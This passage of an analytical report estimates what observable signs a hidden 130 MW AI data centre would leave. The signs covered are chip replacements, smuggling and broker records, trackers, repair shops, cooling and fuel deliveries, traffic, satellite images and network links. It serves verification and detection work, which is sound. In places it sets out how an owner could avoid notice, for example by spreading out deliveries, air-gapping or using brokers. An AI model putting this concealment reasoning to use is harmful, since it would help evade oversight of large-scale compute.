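At an annual failure rate of 1%, an owner could ignore the losses, but at 9% a cluster without replacements would lose a year's worth of computing over five years. At rates in between, letting the cluster shrink costs less than it seems, because spare chips do no work in storage. To get the same total computing at 3%, the owner could install 107,800 accelerators at the start and not replace those that fail. The extra accelerators would cost about $240 million, compared with $356 million for spares, but they would need about 10 MW more power in the first year.

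Both methods still need technicians. Operators usually take a whole server out of a training job when one of its accelerators fails. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this practice in a training run that used 60 servers, kept four more in reserve and had hardware trouble almost every week. At a failure rate of 3% a year, if nobody ever opened a server, only 30% of servers would still have all eight accelerators working after five years (0.97^40). The shrinkage formula holds only if someone moves good accelerators out of broken servers to fill the gaps in others. A site that serves finished models could tolerate more gaps, since a server with seven working accelerators can still answer requests.

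Ordinary clusters keep reserves smaller than a five-year stock because they need them only to keep jobs running during repairs. *LLM360 K2* reports four reserve servers for 60 in use, or 7%. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system with Delta's reliability would need about 5% extra to keep jobs available 99.9% of the time. At the reference facility, a 7% reserve would be about 6,700 accelerators, which would last a little over two years without repairs or deliveries at an annual failure rate of 3%.

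Misjudging the failure rate is a bigger risk than random variation, which would change a total of 15,000 expected replacements by only a few hundred either way. An owner who buys 5,000 spares expecting a 1% failure rate will run out after 20 months if the rate is 3%. Failures early in the hardware's life could use up the stock sooner. The owner then has to find chips that may no longer be in production, or accept a smaller cluster.

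Stocking spares in advance moves the evidence from the operating years to the construction period. The extra 15,000 accelerators would arrive with the first 100,000, in about 13 more lorries, and would fill about 400 m² of floor if the pallets stood side by side. Someone watching the road would not notice the difference, but a chip maker or broker would see an order 15% larger, and no further orders for years.

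### Upgrading to a new generation

Replacing broken chips requires far fewer new chips than replacing working ones that have become outdated. NVIDIA launched the H100 in March 2023 and its next generation, Blackwell, in December 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. At that pace, two or three new generations would appear during the reference facility's five years.

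If its owner upgrades once and keeps the 130 MW power supply, the facility could run about 160,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate Abilene's ratio of 0.81 kW each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts a batch of 50,000 chips, 80% of them Blackwell B200s, as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the upgrade would take about 72,000 chips, or 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 each. SemiAnalysis puts the price of such a rack at $3.9 million with networking and storage, so the upgrade would cost about $3.9 billion.

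If a lorry carries eight racks, the new equipment would need about 125 lorries. Removing the 12,500 old servers would take another 190, unless the owner stored them on site. Over three months, the work would average about 24 lorries a week, compared with two or three a year for replacements at the 3% rate. The new racks also use liquid cooling, so a building designed for air-cooled servers would need new pipework and contractors to install it. For those months, the site would again show the signs of a construction phase.

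The operator would also have to dispose of the old chips. Grunewald and Fist found that Chinese online listings for servers with banned accelerators offered about 1,200 accelerators each on average. Selling 100,000 used H100s would take more than 80 listings of that size. The operator could store or destroy the chips instead, but would give up their resale value.

Chip failures do not force an owner to upgrade. A hidden cluster could run the same chips for five years and fall further behind declared sites, so a lack of upgrade deliveries does not rule out a data centre. Two waves of heavy deliveries a few years apart, at a building whose purpose has not changed, are stronger evidence of one than any count of replacement parts.

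### The records behind the deliveries

Paperwork and people in the trade are better sources of information about replacements than traffic. A few pallets a year are hard to spot on a road, but each accelerator is expensive, has a serial number and was bought from a seller.

The number of installed accelerators can be estimated by dividing annual replacements by the annual replacement rate. Suppose a supplier sends one customer 3,000 replacement H100s a year. The customer runs 100,000 accelerators if the rate is 3%, 300,000 if it is 1%, and about 33,000 if it is 9%. The supplier's records would therefore be good evidence that a large cluster exists, but poor evidence of its size.

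The chip maker would normally have the best records of replacements, because a customer who claims one has to identify the faulty unit and give a delivery address. But someone running smuggled chips would reveal the smuggling by returning one to NVIDIA, so they would presumably buy spares from brokers or have the chips repaired privately. A government with its own chip industry could order replacements at home, where foreign observers have no access to the paperwork.

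Even after legal sales, American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up, according to Grunewald and Fist. US law punishes exporters criminally only for wilful violations, so firms have reason to do only minimal checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and both Chinese law and an agreement with China reportedly limit its investigations in China. Sellers told journalists that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. A search of customs data for accelerators would miss these shipments, so finding none is weak evidence that none arrived.

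### How a hidden site would look among smugglers

Enough chips are smuggled into China that a facility's replacements could go unnoticed among them. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates agree fairly well, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI based part of its model on the earlier one.

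Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first added up published allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for unreported cases. The second multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each sells. The scaling affects the result most. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diversion becomes public, with a range from 10% to 80%. It bases the central figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there are no good data on chip smuggling to check it against.

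The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. The reference facility's first 100,000 accelerators would be about a fifth of that, and 3,000 replacements would be 0.6%. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, so the replacements would amount to about one such order a month. Larger orders attract attention. Epoch AI cites a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by NVIDIA staff. The reference facility would need more than 40 orders of that size to fill its racks.

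Records have so far been most useful when a company bought more hardware than it had space to use. The US Department of Justice alleges that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of chips through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but NVIDIA could account for the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case has established where all the chips went. A gap of 50,000 accelerators would be enough to supply half the reference facility, but stock in transit or late paperwork could easily explain a gap of 3,000.

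Replacement orders can also help an investigator trace the original purchase. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. An owner who buys everything at once can then cut contact with the brokers, but one who orders spares every month remains their customer for five years. If the police arrest a broker in the fourth year, the broker's files may lead them to the original 100,000 accelerators.

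A government may have evidence about a hidden buyer long before journalists can find it. Epoch AI mentions that in the Supermicro case, a long time passed between when the Bureau of Industry and Security blocked shipments to the front company and the public indictment.

### Trackers and location checks

A tracker in a shipment could reveal the facility's address. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, a summary of a news report, American authorities have secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips, but only in shipments already under investigation. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice described it, and five others in the server business knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

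The more shipments a facility receives, the more likely it is that a tracker will reach it. Suppose 1% of consignments carried a tracker that still worked at the final address, which is an invented and probably generous figure. If the owner bought the first 100,000 accelerators in 400 consignments of 250, the chance that at least one had a working tracker would be 98%. For 60 consignments of spares over five years, it would be 45%. Both figures would be lower if smugglers repacked the goods in a third country or if buyers knew that shipments might carry trackers.

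Grunewald and Fist propose a more systematic check. Chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and the American authorities could make regular proof a condition of import. Broken chips would also stop providing proof, so ordinary failures could hide diverted chips. If 3% of a million registered accelerators broke each year, 30,000 would stop providing proof for that reason alone. Filling the reference facility over two years would add 50,000 a year, which should be visible. If the facility's owner collected the same total from many buyers over ten years, the loss would be hard to tell from ordinary breakdowns.

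### Repair shops

Owners who cannot return chips to the maker may send them to independent workshops. Reuters reported in July 2025 that workshops in China were repairing banned NVIDIA accelerators. This trade exists only because the chips are running, so it is evidence of operation, which a smuggled shipment is not. Each repair also lets an outsider read the chip's serial number and see how it has worn.

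These repair shops may be easier to approach than smugglers. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, which is one reason journalists have found so many vendors willing to talk. A repair technician would know who sent a batch of H100s and how often more arrived, though not necessarily where they had been running.

A repair shop's customers would mostly be ordinary companies, because China has hundreds of thousands of smuggled accelerators and many firms with no secret site need spares and repairs. A customer who brings in 50 faulty H100s a week is probably running a large cluster, but a hidden cluster and an ordinary one with banned chips are about equally likely to send in that many. The evidence for a hidden cluster is stronger if the customer has no known data centre, or one too small for the number of chips it sends. A state that wanted secrecy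 could also avoid outside shops by training its own technicians to repair accelerators on site.

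## What else must be delivered, and would the traffic stand out?

Replacement accelerators would fill only a few lorries a year, but a running site also uses coolant, water, fuel, food and ordinary spare parts. How much of this travels by road depends mainly on the site's cooling system and power source. Some designs would need a tanker every few minutes, and others only one or two a month.

### How heat leaves the building

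Two separate liquid circuits cool the newest AI servers. In the first, a pump pushes coolant through channels in a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chip. The warmed coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet about the size of a large wardrobe that contains pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. In the exchanger, thin metal plates let heat pass from the coolant to the second circuit, the building's own water (called facility water), without the liquids mixing.

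The facility water then carries the heat outdoors. There, the site either evaporates water in cooling towers or uses fans to blow air over coils, often with chillers, which work like large refrigerators.

The reference facility's H100 servers are air-cooled, so fans and indoor coils replace the first circuit. The estimates below assume a liquid-cooled cluster of the same power, which uses more supplies. Trane's manual *Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Coolant Distribution Unit* (2025) gives a capacity of up to 1,350 kW per unit, so cooling 130 MW would take at least 97 units.

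| Stage | What it uses up | Amount for 130 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates and coolant | Treated water, glycol, corrosion inhibitor, biocide | At most about 200 m³ every two years |
| Coolant distribution units | Filters, pumps, seals, electrical contacts | About 200 services a year |
| Facility water | Top-up water and treatment chemicals | Up to about 60 m³ a year |
| Chillers, if the site uses them | Refrigerant lost through leaks | About 1 tonne a year |
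| Cooling towers, if the site uses them | Water | About 5,600 m³ a day |

The coolant is typically 75% deionised water and 25% glycol, according to Motivair's *Liquid cooling fluid management* (2026). Motivair, which makes cooling equipment, recommends testing it twice a year at sites with dense AI servers. Dirt, corrosion and microbes can block the cold plates and make the chips overheat, so an operator has good reason to test regularly.

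Vertiv (2025), another manufacturer, calls for services three, six and twelve months after start-up and every six months after that. Each time, technicians check valves, sensors and pumps and take a sample of the fluid. Every two years they drain and refill the coolant circuit and change the filter screen, if necessary. A crew that services four units a day would need 50 days a year for 100 units.

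The amounts of fluid are small. The cabinet of the same unit holds 82 litres of coolant, according to its installation guide (Vertiv, 2025). If the pipes and servers attached to each unit bring the total to 2,000 litres, the site's 100 units would hold 200 m³, and replacing all of it every two years would take seven 30 m³ tankers each time. If the site made its own deionised water, two tankers of glycol would be enough. Routine losses are smaller still. Trane expects about 4 litres to escape when a technician removes a filter, which can be washed and reused. Removing both filters on all 100 units every three months would lose about 3,200 litres a year.

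Refrigerant is harder to estimate because chillers differ in how much they hold and leak. If they held 0.3 kg per kilowatt of cooling and leaked 3% a year, the site would need 1.2 tonnes a year, or about 20 large cylinders.

Ordinary server parts take up little space too. If 2% of the reference facility's 600,000 power supplies, drives and memory modules failed in a year, the site would need 12,000 replacements, which would fit on about 25 pallets, less than one full lorry load. This estimate is generous, since the failure rates reported for IBM's clusters imply at most 7,500 broken servers a year.

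The firms responsible for these visits could know far more than someone watching the gate. Vertiv wants maintenance done or supervised only by people it has trained, and tells customers to buy replacement parts only from Vertiv. Its service records could therefore show that one customer runs about 100 units, each built to cool more than a megawatt of servers. A smelter or paper mill has no use for such equipment, so these records would be much stronger evidence than a flat electricity load. But they would not distinguish an AI cluster from other dense computing, and a government could have its own engineers service domestically made equipment.

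### Water by pipe, or hardly any water

Evaporative cooling needs far more water than tankers could reasonably deliver. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 litres. Evaporation also leaves minerals behind, which operators flush out with more water. A common working figure that includes this is 1.8 litres per kWh. For the reference facility:

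130,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 litres = 5.6 million litres, or about 5,600 m³ a day

A day's cooling water would fill 187 tankers of 30 m³, or one every eight minutes. This assumes that evaporative cooling uses 1.8 litres per kWh, which is 4.2 million US gallons a year per megawatt of computing equipment. That is consistent with a benchmark of millions of gallons a year per megawatt from the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres (reported in Oracle, 2026).

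An owner would supply that much water by pipe rather than by road, since a pipe 30 cm wide could carry it at walking pace. This would remove the traffic, but the water company would have a customer using as much as 37,000 people at 150 litres each a day. A site that pumped from a river or its own wells would avoid the company's meter. Its intake would be about 65 litres a second, which would matter in a dry region or a small stream but not in a large river.

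Water records can also reveal the size of the load. At 1.8 litres per kWh, a site that evaporates 5,600 m³ a day has a load of about 130 MW. The estimate is rough, because many sites evaporate water only in hot weather. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) says that a new cooling design avoids more than 125 million litres of water a year per data centre. At the same rate, that would cool a load of only about 8 MW, so the older design presumably relied on outside air for much of the year.

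Microsoft's new design circulates the same water between the servers and the chillers in a closed loop that builders fill once. At Stargate Abilene, the first fill takes a million US gallons for each of eight buildings, according to *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* by Crusoe, the site's developer. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) gives 2.5 million gallons for each of four buildings at its New Mexico site, spread over two to three years.

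Scaling these figures by IT power gives the reference facility a first fill of 2,800 to 4,800 m³, or 94 to 159 tanker loads. The fill would arrive during construction, as would a stock of spare accelerators bought in advance.

Once the cooling loop is full, it needs very little added water. Oracle (2025) expected cooling maintenance at Abilene to use 12,625 gallons per building each year, which scales to 60 m³ a year for the reference facility, or two tankers. For New Mexico, Oracle forecasts 0 to 1,000 gallons a year. These forecasts differ widely and come from a company that wants to show it uses little water, but in either case an observer would see almost no water deliveries.

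The staff would use more water than the cooling system. At 50 litres a person per shift, the middle-case workforce would need about 6 m³ a day for toilets, washing and cooking. A site without mains water would need a tanker delivery every five days, and perhaps a second tanker to take away sewage.

A data centre said to use closed-loop cooling can still use a lot of water in hot weather. Microsoft says its Mount Pleasant data centre uses about as much water each year as a typical restaurant. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that most of the campus would use the closed-loop design, but that peak use could reach 350,000 gallons (1,300 m³) on the hottest days from May to September. The rest of the campus may evaporate water in hot weather. An observer with only winter water bills would miss that demand.

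Crusoe says operators rarely use its type of closed-loop system on this scale because maintenance and replacement cost more. Cooling with air also takes more electricity than evaporation and needs long rows of outdoor fans, which are easier to see from above than a water pipe. A site that uses less water may therefore be easier to find in other ways.

### Diesel every day, or once a month

A site that made all its own electricity with diesel generators would need even more conspicuous deliveries for its size, because fuel is harder to bring by private pipe. A large generator burns about 0.25 litres per kWh:

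130,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.25 litres = 780,000 litres, or 26 tankers a day

This comes to about 9,500 tankers a year. Fuel suppliers would know of a customer buying 285 million litres a year, and the exhaust would be hard to hide. Gas by pipeline or a nuclear reactor would make more sense for a permanent supply, so a site that receives no fuel tankers does not necessarily buy its electricity from the grid.

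Backup generators use far less. Testing them all for an hour each month at full load would burn 390 m³ of fuel a year, or 13 tankers. The real number would probably be lower, because most tests are shorter or lighter. A 12-hour power cut would burn as much as a year of these tests, and the tankers would arrive soon afterwards. An observer could look for them after a known blackout, though hospitals and ordinary data centres refill their tanks at the same time.

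Not every site uses diesel backup either. Oracle planned to use gas turbines instead of diesel generators at Abilene. A site with a gas connection could test its backup supply without fuel deliveries.

### A day's traffic at the reference facility

Most vehicles at the gate would be staff cars. In the middle case, 190 people each work 1,800 hours a year. In eight-hour shifts, an average of 117 would come in each day, and perhaps 130 on a weekday because the office staff have weekends off. The other numbers in this table are rough allowances for a site with mains water, a grid connection and a closed cooling loop.

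| Purpose | Vehicles on a weekday |
|---|---|
| Staff, one to a car | 130 |
| Service crews, inspectors and visitors | 10 |
| Parcels and spare parts | 3 |
| Food and cleaning supplies | 2 |
| Waste collection | 1 |
| Replacement accelerators | 1 a week |
| Tankers (diesel, coolant, water) | 1 or 2 a month |
| Total | about 146 |

Traffic engineers count each vehicle arrival or departure as one trip. Counted this way, the traffic in the table comes to about 290 trips a day, and only about a dozen of those are for deliveries or waste collection.

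Counts from real sites are higher for the same number of staff. *AWS Data Center Trip Generation Assessment* (Young, 2023) uses gate records from six Virginia campuses belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The records distinguish lorries from cars because lorries have separate card readers. The data cover Tuesdays to Thursdays from January 2022 to January 2023. The campuses had 510 employees and 2,162 trips a day in total, 106 of them by lorry. That is 4.24 daily trips per employee, which would give the reference facility about 810 trips a day.

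If every employee drove to work and back every day, they would make 1,020 trips, less than half the total. Young does not say who made the rest. Contractors, lunch trips and visitors could all contribute, and AWS may not have counted guards as employees. Headcount and traffic are therefore poor predictors of each other.

The table above includes about six delivery and waste vehicles a day. Scaling the AWS data by staff would give about 20 lorries a day, while scaling it by floor area would give seven or eight for a building of 400,000 square feet (37,000 m²). Lorry traffic also varies widely among the six campuses. One with 520,000 square feet had five lorry trips a day, while a smaller one with 435,000 had 36, so no single figure would be a reliable guide to every data centre.

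### How a data centre compares with its neighbours

American planners usually estimate traffic with average rates published by the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body. *Industrial Traffic Typology* (2022) applies these rates to a warehouse and a factory of 400,000 square feet. The data centre row uses Young's rates for the same floor area.

| Site of 400,000 square feet | Car trips a day | Lorry trips a day | Lorries as share of all trips |
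|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, AWS rates | 286 | 15 | 5% |
| Warehouse, ITE rates | 440 | 240 | 35% |
| Factory, ITE rates | 1,720 | 180 | 9% |

A data centre has less traffic than either, and the biggest difference is in lorries. The warehouse has 16 times as many lorry trips. The reference facility could pass for a warehouse by its number of cars, but not by its number of lorries unless the warehouse was half empty or stored goods for years at a time. A lack of lorries could therefore be a more useful sign than frequent deliveries.

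ITE's rate for data centres is 0.99 trips per 1,000 square feet, compared with Young's 0.75. ITE based its figure on only two sites surveyed in the 2010s and advises caution. Young had six sites and a year of records, but he worked for AWS, which supplied the data and needed estimates for its planning applications. The two rates imply 300 to 400 trips a day for the reference facility.

That is too little traffic to require a traffic study in some places. Stafford County, Virginia, requires one only for projects expected to generate 1,000 or more trips a day. *Trip Generation Assessment*, a planning document for a 510,000-square-foot AWS data centre there, uses Young's rates to predict 383 trips a day, so the project needed no study. At those rates, a data centre would have to cover about 1.3 million square feet to need one. An observer relying on published traffic studies would find none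 for many openly declared sites.

Mines and military bases have no comparable rate per square foot, because a mine's traffic depends on its output and a base's depends on the number of people there. A mine that sent out a million tonnes a year in 25-tonne lorries would generate 220 lorry trips a day, though one with a railway might generate almost none. A base where 2,000 people commuted by car would generate at least 4,000 trips a day. The reference facility would generate less than a tenth of the base's traffic, and an observer at the main gate could not distinguish it from the rest.

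Traffic is more useful as evidence when the observer also knows the site's power load. An aluminium smelter drawing 130 MW would make about 81,000 tonnes of metal a year and consume about twice that weight of alumina, its raw material. Carrying both would take about 27 lorry-loads a day, or regular trains or ships. A site with the same load and no freight is unlikely to be a smelter, but, as with staff numbers, the lack of freight does not rule out a cryptocurrency mine.

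Construction traffic is heavier than operating traffic. If each of the 1,100 to 1,400 builders estimated earlier drove alone, they would make 2,200 to 2,800 trips a day, three to nine times the operating total. Kittelson's *Why Data Centers Don't Fit Standard Traffic Assumptions*, an article by a traffic engineering firm, describes the largest surge as coming before the site opens, with later increases when old servers are replaced. The article cites a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 44% of organisations replaced their servers every three years or sooner.

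The owner could make a later surge smaller by spreading out the work. If the upgrade described earlier took two years instead of three months, its roughly 315 lorry-loads would arrive at about three a week, which would be hard to notice at a site that already receives seven lorries a day.

### Vehicles in satellite images

Counting vehicles from space requires sharp images. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose images are free, passes over most places every five days, but its pixels are 10 m across, about twice the length of a car. Commercial satellites with 30 cm pixels can show individual cars and distinguish them from lorries. They can photograph a chosen site daily or more often, but someone has to order and pay for the images, and clouds spoil many of them.

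Epoch AI studies Stargate Abilene more closely than most sites, but its page for the campus had only five high-resolution images in July 2026, about two years after work began. That is too few to establish what routine activity at the site looks like.

The chance of seeing a delivery depends on how often vehicles come and how long they stay. If lorries arrive at a steady average rate, the average number on site is the number of arrivals per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays. Suppose tankers stay half an hour and arrive at all hours, while ordinary lorries stay one hour and come only during a 12-hour day.

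| Traffic | Arrivals | Average number on site | Chance that one daytime image shows at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tankers for evaporative cooling | 187 a day | 3.9 | 98% |
| Diesel tankers for the whole power supply | 26 a day | 0.54 | 42% |
| Ordinary lorries, AWS rate by floor area | 7.5 a day | 0.63 | 46% |
| Warehouse lorries, ITE rate | 120 a day | 10 | nearly 100% |
| Diesel tankers for generator tests | 13 a year | 0.0007 | 0.07% |

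Five images of a site running on diesel would have a 93% chance of showing at least one tanker. If the site used diesel only for generator tests, an observer would need more than 1,300 images on average to see one. A single image showing no lorries during working hours could also cast doubt on a claim that the building is a warehouse. A warehouse that normally has ten lorries at its doors would almost never have none during those hours, whereas the data centre would have none about half the time.

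These calculations wrongly assume that images are taken at random times of day. Sentinel-2 and many other imaging satellites cross a given place at about the same local time, usually in the morning, and ordinary cameras cannot see cars in the dark. Young found that traffic at the AWS campuses peaked between 7 and 9 in the morning, when the busiest hour had 269 trips across all six campuses. The busiest hour after midday fell between 12:30 and 2:15, with 189 trips. From 4 to 6 in the afternoon, when office workers leave, the busiest hour had only 85. The early peak might help identify a data centre, but a satellite that always passes at 10:30 would miss it.

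### Vehicle-movement data

Road data could show movements at every hour. Many cars, lorries and navigation apps send location data to companies that sell traffic information. One of them, INRIX, has partnered with Spatial Risk Systems, a firm that maps buildings and their owners, to sell information about data centre construction to investors.

INRIX's *Detecting Data Center Construction Through Real-World Mobility Signals* describes four signs: more heavy lorries, regular commuting to a previously inactive place, freight from known suppliers, and changes in vehicle types as building progresses. Spatial Risk Systems then uses its map to identify the site's likely owner and satellite images to check the result. This is sales material, and INRIX doesn't give the number of sites it found this way or the rate of false alarms.

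All four signs concern construction, and at least two of them depend on change. A field that suddenly receives 100 lorries a day stands out because it had no such traffic before. A finished data centre may receive the same seven lorries and 140 cars every weekday for years, so an observer has to compare it with other buildings. Traffic would still change when staff start commuting after the builders leave, but that happens at any new factory.

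The data are also limited because only some vehicles report their positions. If 5% did, a database would record about seven of the reference facility's cars on a typical weekday and one delivery vehicle every three or four days. A month would yield roughly 150 car visits and six deliveries, which is enough to establish that people work there but provides little evidence of what they do.

The origin of a delivery may be more revealing than the number of deliveries. INRIX says it can follow freight between suppliers and construction sites. If the same method works for sites already in operation, a van from a server repair firm or a coolant specialist would be much better evidence than ten vans from a supermarket. But a database that records one vehicle in 20 would rarely capture such a van, and the link to the supplier would be lost if the goods changed vehicles at an ordinary depot.

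Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that its public search finds AI data centres through company announcements, news, databases and earlier research. The group then looks for outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI does not identify them by their traffic. It estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is at sites that these methods did not find or that the group has not yet studied, so the size of this gap does not show how many sites are hidden.

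A list of this kind could be used to test whether vehicle data can identify AI data centres. The testers would choose AI data centres that had been running for at least six months and had no building work under way, which would exclude many of the largest campuses because they are still expanding. They would mix these with ordinary data centres, warehouses, factories and cryptocurrency mines of similar size. Analysts would then see only the vehicle records, without names or satellite images, and mark the sites they thought were AI data centres. The results would be the share of AI data centres they found and the share of other sites they marked by mistake.

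The share of ordinary buildings wrongly flagged would matter more for finding a hidden site, because ordinary buildings would far outnumber hidden clusters. To show at the usual 95% confidence that this share is below one in 1,000, a test would need to check about 3,000 ordinary buildings with no false alarms. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would allow about ten false alarms among 10,000 candidates. The test would also use declared data centres, so it would probably overstate the chance of detecting a site whose owner disguised its traffic.

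## What would its network links reveal?

Counting vehicles at the gate does not measure the data that a site sends and receives by cable. The amount of data depends on whether the site trains models on its own, serves users or shares a training run with other sites.

### Training behind an air gap

A training run takes in a large body of text and produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At about four bytes a token, that is 59 TB, which fits on three 20 TB hard drives. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1 TB and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Video takes far more space, but even a petabyte would fit on 50 of the 20 TB drives.

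A training site can therefore be air-gapped, because someone can carry the data in once and the weights out once per model. A weekly courier would add one car to the roughly 146 vehicles that enter on a weekday.

A faint hidden signal would be too slow to replace the courier. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is a paper on data leaks from monitored data centres by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. According to the paper, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kbit/s would take over three years, and a trillion-parameter model would take about 50 years.

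Network operators would have no traffic to report from an air-gapped facility. That would be odd only if the owner claimed to run a commercial data centre, which cannot do business without a connection, rather than a smelter or warehouse, which needs very little connectivity.

### Serving users and remote researchers

Text is small, so serving takes less capacity than the size of the cluster suggests. If each of the reference facility's accelerators produced 1,000 tokens a second, which is generous, the output would be:

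100,000 × 1,000 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3.2 Gbit/s

An ordinary 10 Gbit/s business line could carry that. Real traffic would be heavier because it also includes incoming requests and the addressing and encryption data in every message. MIRI allows single-digit Gbit/s for each pod (a group of racks that works as a unit), at thousands of tokens a second per accelerator. With 576 accelerators to a pod, the reference facility would have 174 pods and need between 170 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s. This range is best read as a ceiling, since few models run that fast on every accelerator at once.

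Network delay hardly restricts where the site can be. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a user 5,000 km away waits an extra 50 milliseconds for the round trip. A link through a high-orbit satellite adds only about half a second. Remote researchers need less capacity than users do, because commands and charts fit into a few Mbit/s. Downloading a 1 TB set of weights, though, would fill a 1 Gbit/s line for a little over two hours.

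Traffic from an AI service rises and falls with its customers' day. A supposed factory whose traffic rises when it is morning in another time zone would deserve a closer look, but the pattern wouldn't show that the site runs AI, because every cloud data centre has the same cycle. If requests pass through a public data centre first, the hidden site's carrier can see only traffic between the two buildings, not the users. A cluster that serves only a government's own analysts would produce much less traffic.

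### Training split across sites

In ordinary multi-site training, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step the sites exchange gradients, which are the proposed adjustments to each parameter, and apply the average. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that means 2 TB per exchange. If a step takes ten seconds, each link has to carry:

2 TB × 8 bits ÷ 10 s = 1.6 Tbit/s

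This is a lot of traffic for one customer, but only a small share of what a cable can carry. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s on each pair of fibres, so the exchange would fill two channels of one pair. Two sites near an existing cable could lease that capacity without digging a trench. This estimate assumes that the accelerators keep calculating while the data travel. If they waited instead, and the owner accepted a 5% delay, the same 2 TB would have to cross in half a second and would need 40 channels.

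A training run would need new cables only at a much larger scale. Epoch AI describes 23 sites with a combined load of 10 GW that would be joined by 4,800 km of fibre to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each link would carry 6,000 Tbit/s over about 120 fibre pairs, with most of the fibre buried beside major highways. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

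Low-communication training reduces the traffic by exchanging results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the change in its weights. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared starting weights and begin the next round from the updated weights. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), published in 2023. If the sites in the example exchange results every 1,000 steps, they can spread the 2 TB over 10,000 seconds, which lowers the average traffic to 1.6 Gbit/s.

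Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, which is 146 times smaller. At that ratio, one update for a trillion-parameter model would be 27 GB.

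| Exchange between sites | Size of one update | Time between exchanges | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 TB | 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Every 1,000 steps | 2 TB | 2.8 hours | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 27 GB | 5 minutes | 730 Mbit/s |
| Every 1,000 steps, compressed | 27 GB | 2.8 hours | 22 Mbit/s |

The compressed rates are for sending only. If a site also had to download updates from 19 others, the rate in the last row would come to about 420 Mbit/s. The 1,000-step interval is also optimistic. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality, and later large runs have used far shorter intervals.

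### How well it has worked

The largest run of this kind with available results trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators, trained it over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round had 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were busy about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. These results are good evidence that the method works, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, they are weak evidence that it could match the best current models.

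Lidin and colleagues report that participants' download speeds were no more than 500 Mb/s, which does not fit their timings. A compressed update of this model is about 2 GB, so each participant had to download 38 GB of updates from the 19 others. That would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second but 76 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, which is close to the reported 70 seconds. The speeds are probably in megabytes. If so, the run needed much faster connections than most homes have. Averaged over a whole round, each participant would have downloaded at about 240 Mb/s.

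Google has tested the approach between its own data centres. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did inside one data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. They concede that the comparison with ordinary training is somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it. In separate tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, quality was nearly the same as with ordinary training.

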